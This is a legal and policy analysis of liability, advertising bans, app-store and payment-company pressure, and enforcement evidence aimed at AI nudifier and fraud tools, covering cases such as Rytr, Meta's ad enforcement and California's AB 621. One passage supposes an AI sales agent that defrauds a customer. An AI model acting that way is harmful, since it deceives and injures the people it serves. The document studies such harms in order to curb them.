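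Negligent entrustment is the most direct way to use that closeness. It means supplying a dangerous thing to someone the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The 2005 Act still allows such claims against gun sellers. In 2012 a mother called a gun shop and begged its manager not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter, according to Everytown Law's *Types of Firearms Litigation*. The shop was warned about one named customer, which is far stronger than knowing that some buyers are dangerous. In a Milwaukee case, a jury awarded nearly $6 million over a gun that a young man used to shoot two police officers, and the parties later settled, the New York State Bar Association reported. The association also quotes the law professor Timothy Lytton, who says that extending the theory to a manufacturer is novel and that no jury has yet considered it.

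An AI developer could face a similar claim if a victim reported an account that was making fake nudes and the company left it open. The victim would not have to prove that the company wanted the abuse to continue, but would have to show that it owed a duty to prevent this type of harm, which is the weakest part of negligence claims over misuse tools.

Ramakrishnan, though a defender of negligence, notes that American negligence law mostly protects people against physical injury and property damage. It requires care against purely financial loss or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Someone who loses savings to a scam has suffered a financial loss, and a teenager whose classmates share a fake nude has suffered mainly an emotional injury. A careless developer might therefore not be liable to either of them.

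Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty so that developers must take care not to release a system that acts in ways that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did the same. The proposal is mainly about models that misbehave, such as an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. It might also cover an image model that undresses a stranger in a photo on request, since a person who altered the photo that way could be liable. The case would be harder if the user tricked the model with a harmless-sounding request, because a person might have been fooled too.

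Even this version would leave liability for most misuse with the user. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet, and thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing the model. Courts have also been reluctant to make sellers screen their customers. Car dealers, for instance, have no duty to check that a buyer holds a driving licence.

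Other scholars, including Gabriel Weil and Renee Henson, argue for strict liability in at least some AI cases. It would spare plaintiffs from having to prove what precautions were reasonable, and it would make developers account for harms that even good precautions fail to prevent. Ramakrishnan objects that it would lead developers to hold back useful abilities. The argument for strict liability is serious for physical catastrophes but much weaker for fake nudes and scam letters. The usual form of strict liability, for abnormally dangerous activities, mainly concerns physical harm, so a victim would have to persuade a court to extend it.

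Justice Jackson's opinion in the Mexico case contains a more basic objection to both approaches. She wrote that Congress passed the 2005 Act because activists were using lawsuits to impose safety measures that legislatures had not adopted, and that it wanted the democratic process to set the terms of gun control. The Act does not protect AI companies, but the same worry applies to lawsuits against them. A jury that decides whether a model's filter was adequate sets a safety standard for everyone who uses the model, after hearing about one victim.

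A legislature could meet that objection by borrowing from New York's gun law. It could require companies that host image models to use reasonable controls against sexual images of real people, and allow victims to sue over emotional injury. The duty would then come from elected lawmakers, so courts would not have to stretch negligence to create it. A company could satisfy much of it by using its own records to close accounts that repeatedly try to undress people in images and to check whether the same customers return under other names, roughly as a careful gun dealer does with a customer who keeps coming back for ten pistols at a time.

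## Advertising restrictions

Advertising restrictions try to stop people from becoming customers, whereas closing accounts deals with existing ones. Many people who would never search a forum for a nudifier will tap on an advertisement for one in their social media feed. The inducement cases showed that advertising is also the best proof of a seller's intent. A ban could therefore reduce demand, or it could lead sellers to describe the same product in coded language, which would deprive plaintiffs of evidence while losing the sellers few customers.

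Losing advertisements as evidence matters more under some laws than others. Minnesota's ban doesn't depend on intent, so prosecutors don't need a slogan to prove a violation. Under the inducement rule, or the Texas law that requires "sole intent", a slogan may be most of the case against the seller. An advertising ban therefore works better alongside a ban on the tool itself than alongside a law that depends on the seller's purpose.

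### What the First Amendment allows

American courts protect advertising less than political or artistic speech, and they don't protect an offer to do something illegal. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973), the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women, because hiring on that basis was illegal. In the Flipside decision on drug pipes, the Court applied the same reasoning to a shop's displays. It wrote that even if promoting illegal drug use counts as speech, it is commercial speech that the government may ban.

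Courts review restrictions on advertisements for lawful products under a test from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), which struck down New York's ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. If an advertisement concerns lawful activity and isn't misleading, the state must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial state interest and is no broader than necessary. Courts have since required only a reasonable fit between the restriction and its goal, but they also demand evidence that the restriction will work.

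In 1996, Rhode Island lost a case over its ban on advertising liquor prices, partly because it hadn't shown that the ban would noticeably reduce drinking. Massachusetts had better evidence in *Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly* (2001), where the Supreme Court accepted that advertising encourages children to use cigars and smokeless tobacco. The state still lost, because its ban on outdoor advertising near schools and playgrounds would have covered almost all of some areas, and adults can lawfully buy the products.

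Advertising for misuse tools is hard to judge when selling the tool is lawful but many customers use it unlawfully. A court then has to decide what the advertisement proposes. "Undress your classmate" proposes the abuse, and the *Flipside* decision suggests that a state could ban that slogan even if the app is legal. "Put any face in any video" proposes something lawful, so the state would have to meet the *Central Hudson* test to restrict it, even if most people who respond want pornography. The answer may also differ between states. In a state that punishes sharing a fake nude but not making one, an offer to make one is arguably an offer of a lawful service.

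### Minnesota's clause on promotion

Minnesota avoids much of this difficulty by making the service itself illegal. According to the text published by the Minnesota House of Representatives, nobody may "advertise or promote" a service that nudifies pictures or lets users nudify them. An advertisement for such a service offers an illegal transaction, so the First Amendment doesn't protect it while the ban on the service stands. If xAI persuades the courts that Minnesota can't apply the ban to a general tool such as Grok, the state will probably have to defend the advertising clause for those tools under *Central Hudson*.

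The advertising clause would be hard to defend as written. The ban on supplying a service applies to whoever owns or controls it, but this one begins with "No person", which covers affiliates, influencers and advertising agencies. It also doesn't require payment, so a pupil who recommends a nudifier in a group chat may be breaking the law. Because the pupil isn't selling anything, a court would probably give the recommendation more protection than an advertisement.

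The clause also depends on the service's functions rather than the advertisement's content. Read literally, it forbids a billboard that promotes Grok as a source of football scores if Grok will also alter photographs to make people appear nude. A legislature could permit the football billboard by limiting the clause to advertisements that present or hint at the nude function, but prosecutors would then have to argue over whether an advertisement hints at it.

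A seller based in a state without such a ban might cite *Bigelow v. Virginia* (1975), in which the Supreme Court overturned a newspaper editor's conviction for advertising abortions that were legal in New York. The comparison is weak, because women had to travel to New York for the service, whereas a customer in Minnesota can use a nudifier at home.

The penalties don't fit advertisers well either. The maximum penalty of $500,000 applies to each unlawful "access, download, or use", and an advertisement is none of these. If an affiliate's banner brings forty customers to a nudifier, the affiliate could argue that only the site owes those penalties. The attorney general could still use general enforcement powers against the affiliate, for example by seeking an injunction.

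The advertising clause may help victims more than it helps the state. The law lets victims sue "the person who violated this section" over an unlawfully nudified picture, and someone who promotes a nudifier has violated the section. An American influencer is much easier to sue and collect from than an anonymous site. But the victim would probably have to show that the influencer's promotion led to the picture.

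### Rytr and the means of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Courts have long applied this power to companies that give other people the means to mislead the public, a theory called "means and instrumentalities". The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which the theory may apply:

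- a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers;
- the product is inherently deceptive;
- the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive people.

"Reason to know" is far easier to prove than the intent that copyright law has required since Cox.

In September 2024 the FTC used the theory against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant had a function that wrote detailed product reviews from very little input. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged in its complaint that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the function's "likely only use" was to produce fake ones. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC approved an order that barred it from offering or promoting any service for generating reviews.

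Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that the theory would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones, and that treating an AI tool as illegal because someone might use it for fraud would turn honest innovators into lawbreakers. Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

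In its new decision, the FTC said the complaint never alleged that anyone had published a fake review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew or should have known of such deception. It also said the tool had an honest use, drafting reviews for real customers to edit. President Trump had told the FTC in his AI Action Plan to reconsider orders that burdened AI innovation, so the change of government probably mattered as much as the legal argument.

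The missing allegation was a real gap in the case, but the comparison with pencils is weak. Unlike a pencil maker, Rytr had records of what each customer generated, and nobody buys enough products to write thousands of honest reviews. There might have been an innocent explanation, such as an agency drafting reviews for many clients, but the volume gave Rytr a reason to ask. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the theory, and a future commission could bring a similar case with evidence of published fake reviews traced to heavy users.

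The theory suits fraud tools. A fake-passport generator is close to inherently deceptive, and someone who sells a scam chatbot on a stolen-card forum has reason to know what the customers will do with it. The theory suits nudifiers less well, because a pupil who makes a fake nude isn't usually engaged in commerce. The FTC's separate power over unfair practices may be a better fit. It covers practices that cause substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits don't outweigh it. But the FTC would have to persuade a court that the woman in the picture, who never used the service, counts as a consumer.

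### Evidence from DDoS-for-hire

No good study has measured how an advertising ban affects the use of nudifiers. The best evidence comes from booters, websites that sell DDoS attacks, which flood a computer or website with traffic until it goes offline. Booters typically charge $10 to $20 a month, and many of their customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Their operators claim that the service is for testing networks, much as a nudifier's operator might call it an adult art tool.

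*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used decoy servers that recorded attacks as they happened. It modelled weekly attack totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for seasonal variation and long-term growth, and looked for drops that coincided with police action or other disruptions. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) used the same type of data to test the effect of police advertising in six countries. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied later seizures of booter websites.

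| Measure | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, bans booter advertisements, October 2016 | Down 30% | 13 weeks |
| British police buy warning advertisements on Google, December 2017 to June 2018 | British growth stops while American growth continues | Until about August 2018 |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | Down 32% | 10 weeks |
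| Police in six European countries buy warning advertisements, 2021–22 | No significant change in five of seven campaigns; one rise, one fall | No consistent effect |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | Down 20–40% | About six weeks |
| Police seize 13 more domains, May 2023 | No clear change | None |

The HackForums ban comes closest to testing an advertising restriction. The forum also closed its section on booters, after a telephone call between its owner and an FBI agent. Attacks on British targets fell by 48 per cent, but those on Polish targets did not. Police had arrested the alleged operators of two booters in the previous weeks, so the ban may not explain the whole fall. Some sellers moved to a new forum, which had almost 800 members when it closed in 2018. Others set up their own channels on Discord and Telegram, according to Vu and colleagues. Regular customers could follow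 them there, but newcomers no longer had one central place to find a seller.

For a few thousand pounds, Britain's National Crime Agency ran Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booter services, which sell DDoS attacks, that such attacks were illegal. In 2017 attacks had been growing in both Britain and the United States, with trends of 3.2 and 5.3 on a common scale. During the campaign the British trend fell to −0.1, while the American one rose to 6.8. Growth in Britain resumed within about two months of the campaign's end, although Collier and colleagues called the reduction lasting.

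That result hasn't been consistently repeated elsewhere. Moneva and Leukfeldt compared the six countries that ran campaigns with six similar countries that didn't. Attacks rose by 29.6 per cent during one Dutch campaign and fell by 36.1 per cent during the Portuguese one, and none of the other five changes was statistically significant. Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that British police were also visiting potential offenders at home during the earlier campaign, which may explain part of its success.

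The later study could easily have missed a modest effect. Attacks on Danish targets fell by 27 per cent, but the weekly numbers were so erratic that this could have been chance. The study also grouped attacks by the victim's country. In one booter's records, only 48 per cent of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands, so Dutch advertisements could not have influenced the rest. Warning advertisements may still be worthwhile because they are cheap. The Netherlands Police have spent more than €60,000 on them since 2021 and received over 27,000 clicks, or roughly €2.20 per click.

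Website seizures reduced attacks more than most of the warnings did, but the reductions didn't last either. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a separate study of the FBI's 2018 operation, also found only a temporary reduction. After the December 2022 seizures, more than half of the sites came back, typically within a day, but their new addresses attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. Attacks recovered anyway, probably because customers found other booters or other methods. Advertising is one way for a seller to win back customers after losing a familiar address, so the effects of a seizure should last longer if the seller can't advertise the new one.

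Search engines could make tools built for misuse harder to find. Between April and August 2024, the National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 requests to remove booters from its results, and Vu and colleagues report that booters have now almost disappeared from search engines. They don't report how this affected the number of attacks.

Researchers could run a similar test on nudifiers by showing warnings to people who search for "undress app" in some American states and comparing visits to nudifier sites with those from other states. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite an experiment in which some warning banners halved visits to a "barely legal" pornography website. Such a website is much closer to the nudifier trade than DDoS attacks are, although the experiment doesn't show whether the people who left went to another site.

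### Meta's ban on nudifier advertisements

Meta already bans advertisements for nudifiers on Facebook and Instagram, but Indicator counted more than 25,000 of them in 2025. In June 2025 Meta announced new technology to detect them. Indicator and the American Sunlight Project, a research group, then found 4,215 more, for 15 services. Between February and about September 2026, Indicator found at least 11,336. That is about 1,600 a month, compared with about 2,100 in 2025, but both figures are minimum counts, so the number of ads may not have fallen.

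Meta eventually removed 85.7 per cent of the 2026 advertisements. This figure is a poor measure of how many people saw them, because an advertisement may have run before Meta removes it. The 4,215 advertisements from 2025 reached about 360,000 people in the European Union and Britain, or roughly 85 per advertisement. When a seller runs many advertisements that each reach so few people, losing any one of them has little effect on its reach.

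Sellers disguise what they offer. Many advertisements avoid full nudity or put a few nude frames in a longer video, which makes them harder for automated filters to catch. Claims Journal's *Meta Sues Hong Kong Firm in Crackdown on Deepfake Nude Apps* (2025) describes sellers switching to harmless pictures and new domain names. Meta told Indicator that the publication's latest findings were another case of criminals adapting to get around moderation. But 5,909 of the 11,336 advertisements, more than half, promoted sites or publishers that Indicator had already documented and shared with Meta. A list of names would have caught those advertisements even if their pictures hid their purpose.

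Even perfect enforcement on Meta would mainly affect smaller sellers. According to Indicator, nudifiers that advertise on Meta usually get tens of thousands of visits a month, while the most popular ones often rely on adult websites, content creators and repeat customers. Some of the advertisements led to services that didn't deliver the promised nudes. A stricter ban would keep newcomers small and deter some casual buyers, including teenagers on Instagram, but it would have little effect on the leading sites and might protect them from competition.

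### CrushAI and the resellers

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI network of nudifiers. The complaint, filed in Hong Kong, alleged more than 87,000 advertisements that broke Meta's rules (Duffy, 2025, *Meta sues Joy Timeline HK over alleged abuse of ad rules*). The network had used dozens of domains and hundreds of advertiser accounts. The day before Meta announced the suit, Indicator quickly found 13 live advertisements for a CrushAI site and more than 100 for other nudifiers.

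Meta doesn't appear to have announced any result in its suit against Joy Timeline. Even a complete win might not shut down the nudifiers, because the suit's stated aim was to stop the company from advertising them on Meta's platforms. The suit did name a company behind an otherwise elusive network, which may help a prosecutor or victim who wants to take further legal action.

Many other advertisements reach Meta through resellers. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, so Chinese companies generally have to advertise on them through one of eleven agencies that Meta has chosen as resellers. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* traced more than 7,600 advertisements for apps that could nudify women to one of these agencies, GatherOne. At least two dozen Facebook pages linked to GatherOne kept advertising after Meta removed some of their advertisements.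 One page ran 340 more after Meta removed an advertisement under its policy on child sexual exploitation.

Only about 40 of the advertisements in Indicator's 2026 audit appeared to be connected to GatherOne. The two counts may therefore cover mostly different advertisements, and the true total could be well above either. The investigators could trace GatherOne because EU law makes platforms disclose who paid for an advertisement. But Indicator's 2025 audit found that Meta had accepted names such as "ddd" and "111" in those disclosures, though Meta's records for Singapore and Taiwan were more accurate.

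Meta has a financial reason to be lenient. It earned $18.35 billion from China in 2024, about a tenth of its revenue. According to internal documents seen by Reuters, Meta calculated that about 19 per cent of that money came from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Reuters also reported that Meta doesn't act immediately when its systems flag a reseller's advertisements. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* linked other resellers, including one that the Chinese government controls, to advertisements containing child abuse material. In August 2026, US Senator Warner (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had repeatedly let such advertisements appear.

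Resellers are easier to influence than the sellers they represent because there are only a few of them, Meta knows who they are, and each would lose a valuable business if Meta dropped it. Meta could fine a reseller for every nudifier advertisement it places, which would give it a reason to check its clients. Publicity from the Tech Transparency Project's findings was enough for GatherOne to say it had stopped accepting new advertising accounts for nudify, face-swap and AI-girlfriend services. That statement doesn't cover clients who already had accounts.

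## Liability for app stores, hosts and payment companies

GatherOne stopped accepting new nudifier accounts after bad publicity alone. Other firms that nudifiers depend on might respond to the same pressure. A seller needs a web host, a web address, a way to take money and sometimes a place in an app store. The few companies that supply these services have assets that a court can reach, and they can close an account without waiting for a trial. When the seller is judgment-proof, they may be the only defendants worth suing. But they provide the same routine services to millions of lawful customers, and judges have been reluctant to hold companies liable for such services.

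### A few firms serve most nudifiers

Lakatos found that Amazon or Cloudflare hosted or delivered 62 of the 85 sites in the 2025 sample, and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 181 sites in 2026 and found that they similarly relied on a few providers for services that customers rarely notice.

| Service | Main suppliers | What a site loses without it |
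|---|---|---|
| Page delivery and protection from attacks | Cloudflare, 104 of 181 sites | Speed, and cover for its real host's address |
| Domain registration | Namecheap, 65 of 181 | Its web address, until it registers another |
| Security certificates | Google Trust Services and Let's Encrypt, 88 per cent between them | Visitors whose browsers warn them away |
| Visitor tracking | Google Tag Manager, 93 of 181 | Data on which promotions work |
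| Sign-in | Google, 53 of 85 | Customers who won't create a separate account |

A seller can replace most of these services within days. Cloudflare often delivers pages stored on another company's servers, so a site it drops may stay online. Dropping the site would still let investigators see which company hosts it. Search engines may matter more than any service in the table. Unpaid search results brought 40.3 million of the 161 million visits that the ten busiest sites received in three months.

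In a six-week search, Morgan, Farid and Nightingale (2026) found 88 sites hosting nonconsensual sexual images, mostly of celebrities and other women in public life. These sites publish images and do not sell tools, so the study doesn't measure the nudifier market. Cole (2026) reported in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* that the dominant suppliers to these sites were Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton's email service. The first three are also the main suppliers to nudifiers.

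WordPress objected that anyone can install its free software and that the makers have no control over the sites that use it. Farid replied that WordPress.com, a separate service, does host sites. A law on suppliers has to make the same distinction, because a company can end a service but can't withdraw software that people have already copied. Google told Cole that it couldn't investigate without a list of the sites. Suppliers often don't know whom they are serving, so somebody has to tell them.

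### San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google

App stores have less excuse for not knowing, because they review every app before they sell it. In July 2026, city attorney David Chiu sent letters giving Apple and Google 28 days to remove 13 apps and cut ties with their developers. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026) lists eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's. According to TechSpot, the city argues that both companies aid and abet illegal sales because they carry the apps, handle customers' payments and keep a share of the money.

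The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published in January 2026, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress a woman or put her in a bikini. Of these, 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps, which had earned $117 million over their lifetimes. The stores take up to 30 per cent, so Apple and Google together had made at most about $35 million, less than some accounts suggest.

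In October the same group reported $3.9 billion in revenue for 135 apps. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, described this as money that Apple and Google had made, and named Grok as one of the apps. The apps earned the money, and the stores' share would be at most $1.2 billion. The average app had earned $29 million, compared with $1.8 million in January, so large general apps probably account for much of the October total, whether or not Grok is one of them. Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, released in April, left Grok out because it refused to undress the women in the test photographs.

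The October total also includes tools that could only add a bikini or lingerie, and Apple disputed the label for some editing apps, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026). Nobody has published an estimate of what the stores earn from features that create nude images alone.

### What a warning achieves without a statute

Chiu's letters put Apple and Google on notice, but since *Cox*, notice alone is no longer enough for contributory copyright liability. *Taamneh* also weighs against liability for aiding and abetting under general law, because Apple and Google offer nudifier developers the same terms as every other developer. A standard commission looks more like FedEx's shipping charges than the special discounts that led to the morphine supplier's conviction.

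A plaintiff would therefore need evidence that the stores did something beyond carrying the apps. The Tech Transparency Project found such evidence in April. When its researchers searched, both stores suggested new search terms that led to more nudifiers. Both also sold advertisements for nudifiers, and a search for "deepfake" in Apple's store returned an advertisement for a face-swap app that put a clothed woman's face on a topless body. The stores would answer that their software treats every app the same way, which is roughly the argument social-media companies used successfully when they were sued over ISIS.

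The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of someone without consent, including a fake. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Neither provision covers the tools used to make the images, so a victim can't use the Act to make an app store delete an app or a host close a site. Ding and Suresh (2025) placed the Act among measures against distribution, which apply only after someone has made an image.

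### How California's AB 621 reaches suppliers

California's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) goes further by letting victims and public prosecutors sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the making and publishing of fake sexual images. Recklessness is easier to prove than the conscious participation that *Taamneh* required. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

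The statute also sets out when a notice creates liability. A victim or prosecutor sends the supplier evidence that it is serving a "deepfake pornography service", through the supplier's published complaints channel if it has one. The notice must name the service, describe what the supplier does for it and give contact details. The supplier then has 30 days to take "all necessary steps" to stop. If it doesn't, a court will presume that it broke the law unless the supplier persuades the court otherwise. A judge can extend the deadline to protect a police investigation.

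The notice procedure covers only services whose "primary purpose" is making deepfake pornography. A site that advertises undressing "any woman" clearly qualifies. The 13 apps in Chiu's letters are harder cases because, as TechSpot noted, their developers mainly advertise them for swapping faces.

The definition also matters because the law treats the operator of a deepfake pornography service as having both created and published the image, even if it sent the image to only one customer. For any other app, a plaintiff has to find someone who made a fake and then published it. A boy who makes a fake of a classmate with a general face-swap app and keeps it on his phone hasn't broken this law, so the store that sold him the app hasn't helped him break it.

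Only a victim or a public prosecutor can start the 30 days, so the reports by the Tech Transparency Project and Indicator have no legal effect on a supplier under this procedure. Victims rarely know which tool made the picture, so prosecutors will probably send most of the useful notices. One city attorney could send Cloudflare evidence about all 104 nudifiers it serves in the Institute's sample. The basic penalty in a prosecutor's case is $25,000 per violation, so Cloudflare would face at least $2.6 million in penalties if it ignored them. The penalty rises to $50,000 per violation if there is malice.

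The size of the penalty depends largely on what counts as a violation, which the statute doesn't define. The average app in the January audit would have earned the stores at most about $550,000 in commission. If each app were one violation, a store could pay $25,000 and keep most of that money. If each fake image were a violation, the penalties for 22 images would take all of it.

### Whether section 230 protects an app store

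AB 621 doesn't apply to anything that section 230 protects. Section 230, a federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. An app store doesn't write the apps it sells, and deciding whether to carry one is much like a publisher's decision. Section 230 is therefore a strong defence against a claim that Apple should have removed an app.

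Section 230 is a weaker defence against claims about payments. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), a federal appeals court let a city penalise websites for processing bookings of unlicensed holiday lets, because the companies could obey without removing any listing. In 2022 a federal trial judge in California ruled that Section 230 protected Apple, Google and Facebook from claims about carrying and promoting casino-style game apps, but not from claims about processing players' payments. Other courts don't have to follow the California ruling.

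These cases help explain the wording of San Francisco's letters, which Malwarebytes read as an attack on payment systems rather than content moderation. A service doesn't lose its protection just by taking a commission, since most websites profit from what users post. But a claim that Apple must stop collecting money for an app doesn't require Apple to act as a publisher.

The law on ranking is less settled. Most courts have treated arranging other people's material as part of publishing it, but in 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech. By that reasoning, a store might be responsible for its search suggestions and rankings. The store might reply that its suggestions come from what other users typed.

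Section 230 also doesn't protect a company from claims over its own promises. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), users lost money to a fake cryptocurrency app. The appeals court held that section 230 barred claims over Apple's failure to keep the app out, but not claims over Apple's statements that its store was safe. Apple told the Tech Transparency Project in October that it designed the App Store to be "a safe and trusted place for users". A parent who relied on such a statement might have a claim if a child then used a nudifier from the store on a classmate's picture. The classmate probably wouldn't, because she didn't rely on anything Apple said.

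Section 230 leaves payment companies more exposed than app stores and hosts, even though they know less about a nudifier. An app store that has reviewed the app, or a host that stores the whole site, can argue that the plaintiff is treating it as a publisher. A card processor can't make that argument because it publishes nothing, and it may see only a company name and an amount.

Section 230 doesn't restrict federal criminal law, so Congress could get around it by making it a federal crime to supply nudifiers. Prosecutors could then charge a store or host that deliberately helped a seller. In November 2026 senators warned Apple and other companies to crack down on these apps or face congressional action, according to AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026).

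### What removals have achieved

Apple and Google have removed apps quickly when reporters named them. After the January audit, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google removed 31. In April, Apple removed 15 more and Google removed seven. Indicator says the two companies removed 43 face-swap apps after one of its audits, and that Google cut off sign-in for 23 nudifier sites. By 28 September, Apple had removed 25 of the apps in the October audit and Google had removed six.

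Each new audit still found many apps that could undress women or show them scantily clad. The results can't show whether the stores are getting worse at keeping these apps out, because the researchers searched more widely each time. In April they tried seven search terms and tested the first ten results for each. In October they tried fourteen terms and tested the first fifteen results, on four accounts. About 40 per cent of the apps they tested in April had these features, but they had chosen search terms likely to find such apps.

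Some developers changed their products rather than lose them. Two apps that produced topless images in January, DreamFace and RemakeFace, produced only bikini pictures in April. The Polish developer of a dress-up app with more than 10 million downloads strengthened its Android filters on the day it answered the researchers' questions. A Tokyo developer whose chat app had produced a topless picture using Grok said it had tightened its moderation settings, and kept using Grok. These companies had lawful products to protect, so the threat of removal gave them a reason to restrict nude images. A dedicated nudifier would have less reason to do so, because it would have nothing left to sell.

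Removing an app from a store also doesn't delete the copies people have already installed. The Tech Transparency Project found that apps still worked on its test phones after the stores had withdrawn them. Ending the developer's account, as Chiu demanded, might do more, because it could stop payments from people who already had the app.

### Payment cut-offs

A payment company can reduce a seller's profit without finding out who runs the site. The average nudifier in the earlier example has revenue of $424,000 and costs of half that. Suppose losing card payments halves its revenue because many customers won't bother to buy cryptocurrency. If half its costs vary with sales, its yearly profit drops from $212,000 to $53,000. A fine with a 10 per cent chance of being collected each year would have to be about $1.6 million to cause the same expected loss.

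Losing card payments could reduce a seller's profit more than it reduces the number of victims, because it doesn't directly affect users who never pay. Those users would be affected only if the seller closed or offered fewer free images, and a less profitable seller might do either.

Nobody knows how many customers would give up if they could not pay by card, and sellers have already prepared for losing card payments. When a card payment actually buys cryptocurrency, the customer's bank may never learn what the money was for. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found one site that accepted 12 cryptocurrencies. At least four of the 28 sites it studied in detail accepted Telegram Stars. Apple and Google handle the purchase of Stars, but the customer then pays the nudifier inside Telegram, so Telegram is better placed to stop that payment.

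Official pressure has had no clear effect so far. Sherman reports that 47 state and territory attorneys general wrote to technology and financial companies in August 2025, urging them to act against this material. In March 2026 the Institute still found references to Square on 39 of its 181 sites, to Stripe on at least 25 and to PayPal on 20. The Institute didn't check whether the payments went through. Some sellers may display a payment company's logo only to reassure customers, in which case the company would have no account to close.

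An investigator could buy the cheapest package on each site to identify the company that processes the payment, then send that company the evidence. Most packages cost $10 to $20, so testing all 181 sites once would cost about $1,800 to $3,600. Repeating the purchases a month later would show how many sellers had found a new processor, which is the figure enforcers need most.

### Apps that hide the function

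Developers can respond to a stricter store by hiding what their app does. They can add the nudifying function after Apple has approved the app, which Apple calls "bait-and-switch", or put it behind a paywall, where a reviewer who doesn't pay won't see it. The Tech Transparency Project used only free features in its January and April tests, so it may have missed some nudifiers.

On 16 October 2026 Apple explicitly banned apps that generate intimate images without consent and tightened its rule against "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features". Sherman dismissed the change as the bare minimum because Apple's existing rules already covered such apps. About two weeks later, Wired reported on the network of more than 400 apps and sites that conceal deepfake tools. Many of the apps were probably on sale before the new rule, so their discovery shows how much Apple's earlier reviews missed, not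 that the rule failed.

A small watchdog group tested the apps by uploading an AI-generated photograph of a clothed woman and asking each app to undress her. A store could repeat that test after every update and at random times in between, using ordinary accounts with paid subscriptions. Random tests matter because an app can fetch its menus from the developer's server, so it can change what it offers without an update. A court deciding whether a store was reckless could reasonably ask why the store hadn't run the same test.

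### The cost to lawful services

Banks and payment companies already avoid lawful adult businesses. In August 2021 OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, announced a ban on explicit content and blamed its banks, then dropped the plan within a week. In July 2025, after campaigners complained to payment companies about games that depicted rape, the games shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search, though most were unrelated to the complaint.

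AB 621 could have the same effect. Suppose the host in the earlier example earns $1,000 a year from the account of a site that lawfully makes erotic pictures of invented people, and receives a notice wrongly calling the site a deepfake pornography service. Even a 5 per cent chance of a $25,000 penalty has an expected cost of $1,250, more than the host earns from the account in a year. Section 230 also protects services that remove material in good faith, so the site would struggle to sue the host for closing its account.

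App stores face a similar choice over editing software. Kindroid, whose AI companion had produced a bikini picture from an uploaded photograph, told the Tech Transparency Project that swimwear isn't sexual content. A store that treated every app that can make such a picture as a nudifier would lose clothes-fitting tools and many general photo editors. Testing only for nudity would spare most of them, but it would allow fake bikini pictures that humiliate real women.

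The California Legislature gave the accused service no way to answer a notice and set no penalty for sending a false one. American copyright law has both. If a host removes a video after a complaint, the person who posted it can object, and the host can restore it unless the complainant goes to court. A lawful site could easily use a similar right, but a dedicated nudifier would gain little from it because its owner would have to give a name and an address.

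## What open-weight distribution changes

A web host that receives a notice can close the user's account, but the developer of an open-weight model has no comparable control. Once the developer posts the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and alter it. The developer can take down the page but not the copies, and it usually never learns what people do with them.

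Many nudifiers already depend on open-weight models. When an app uses a hosted model, the model's owner can cut off its access, as xAI could have done to the Tokyo developer whose chat app made a topless picture with Grok. Nobody can cut off a seller who runs a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion in this way.

### Publishers who earn almost nothing

Individuals, not companies, make most of the fine-tuned variants that depict real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing modified image models. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Four-fifths of the variants were LoRAs, the small add-on files described earlier. The researchers labelled about 2,000 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand and found that 96 per cent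 depicted women.

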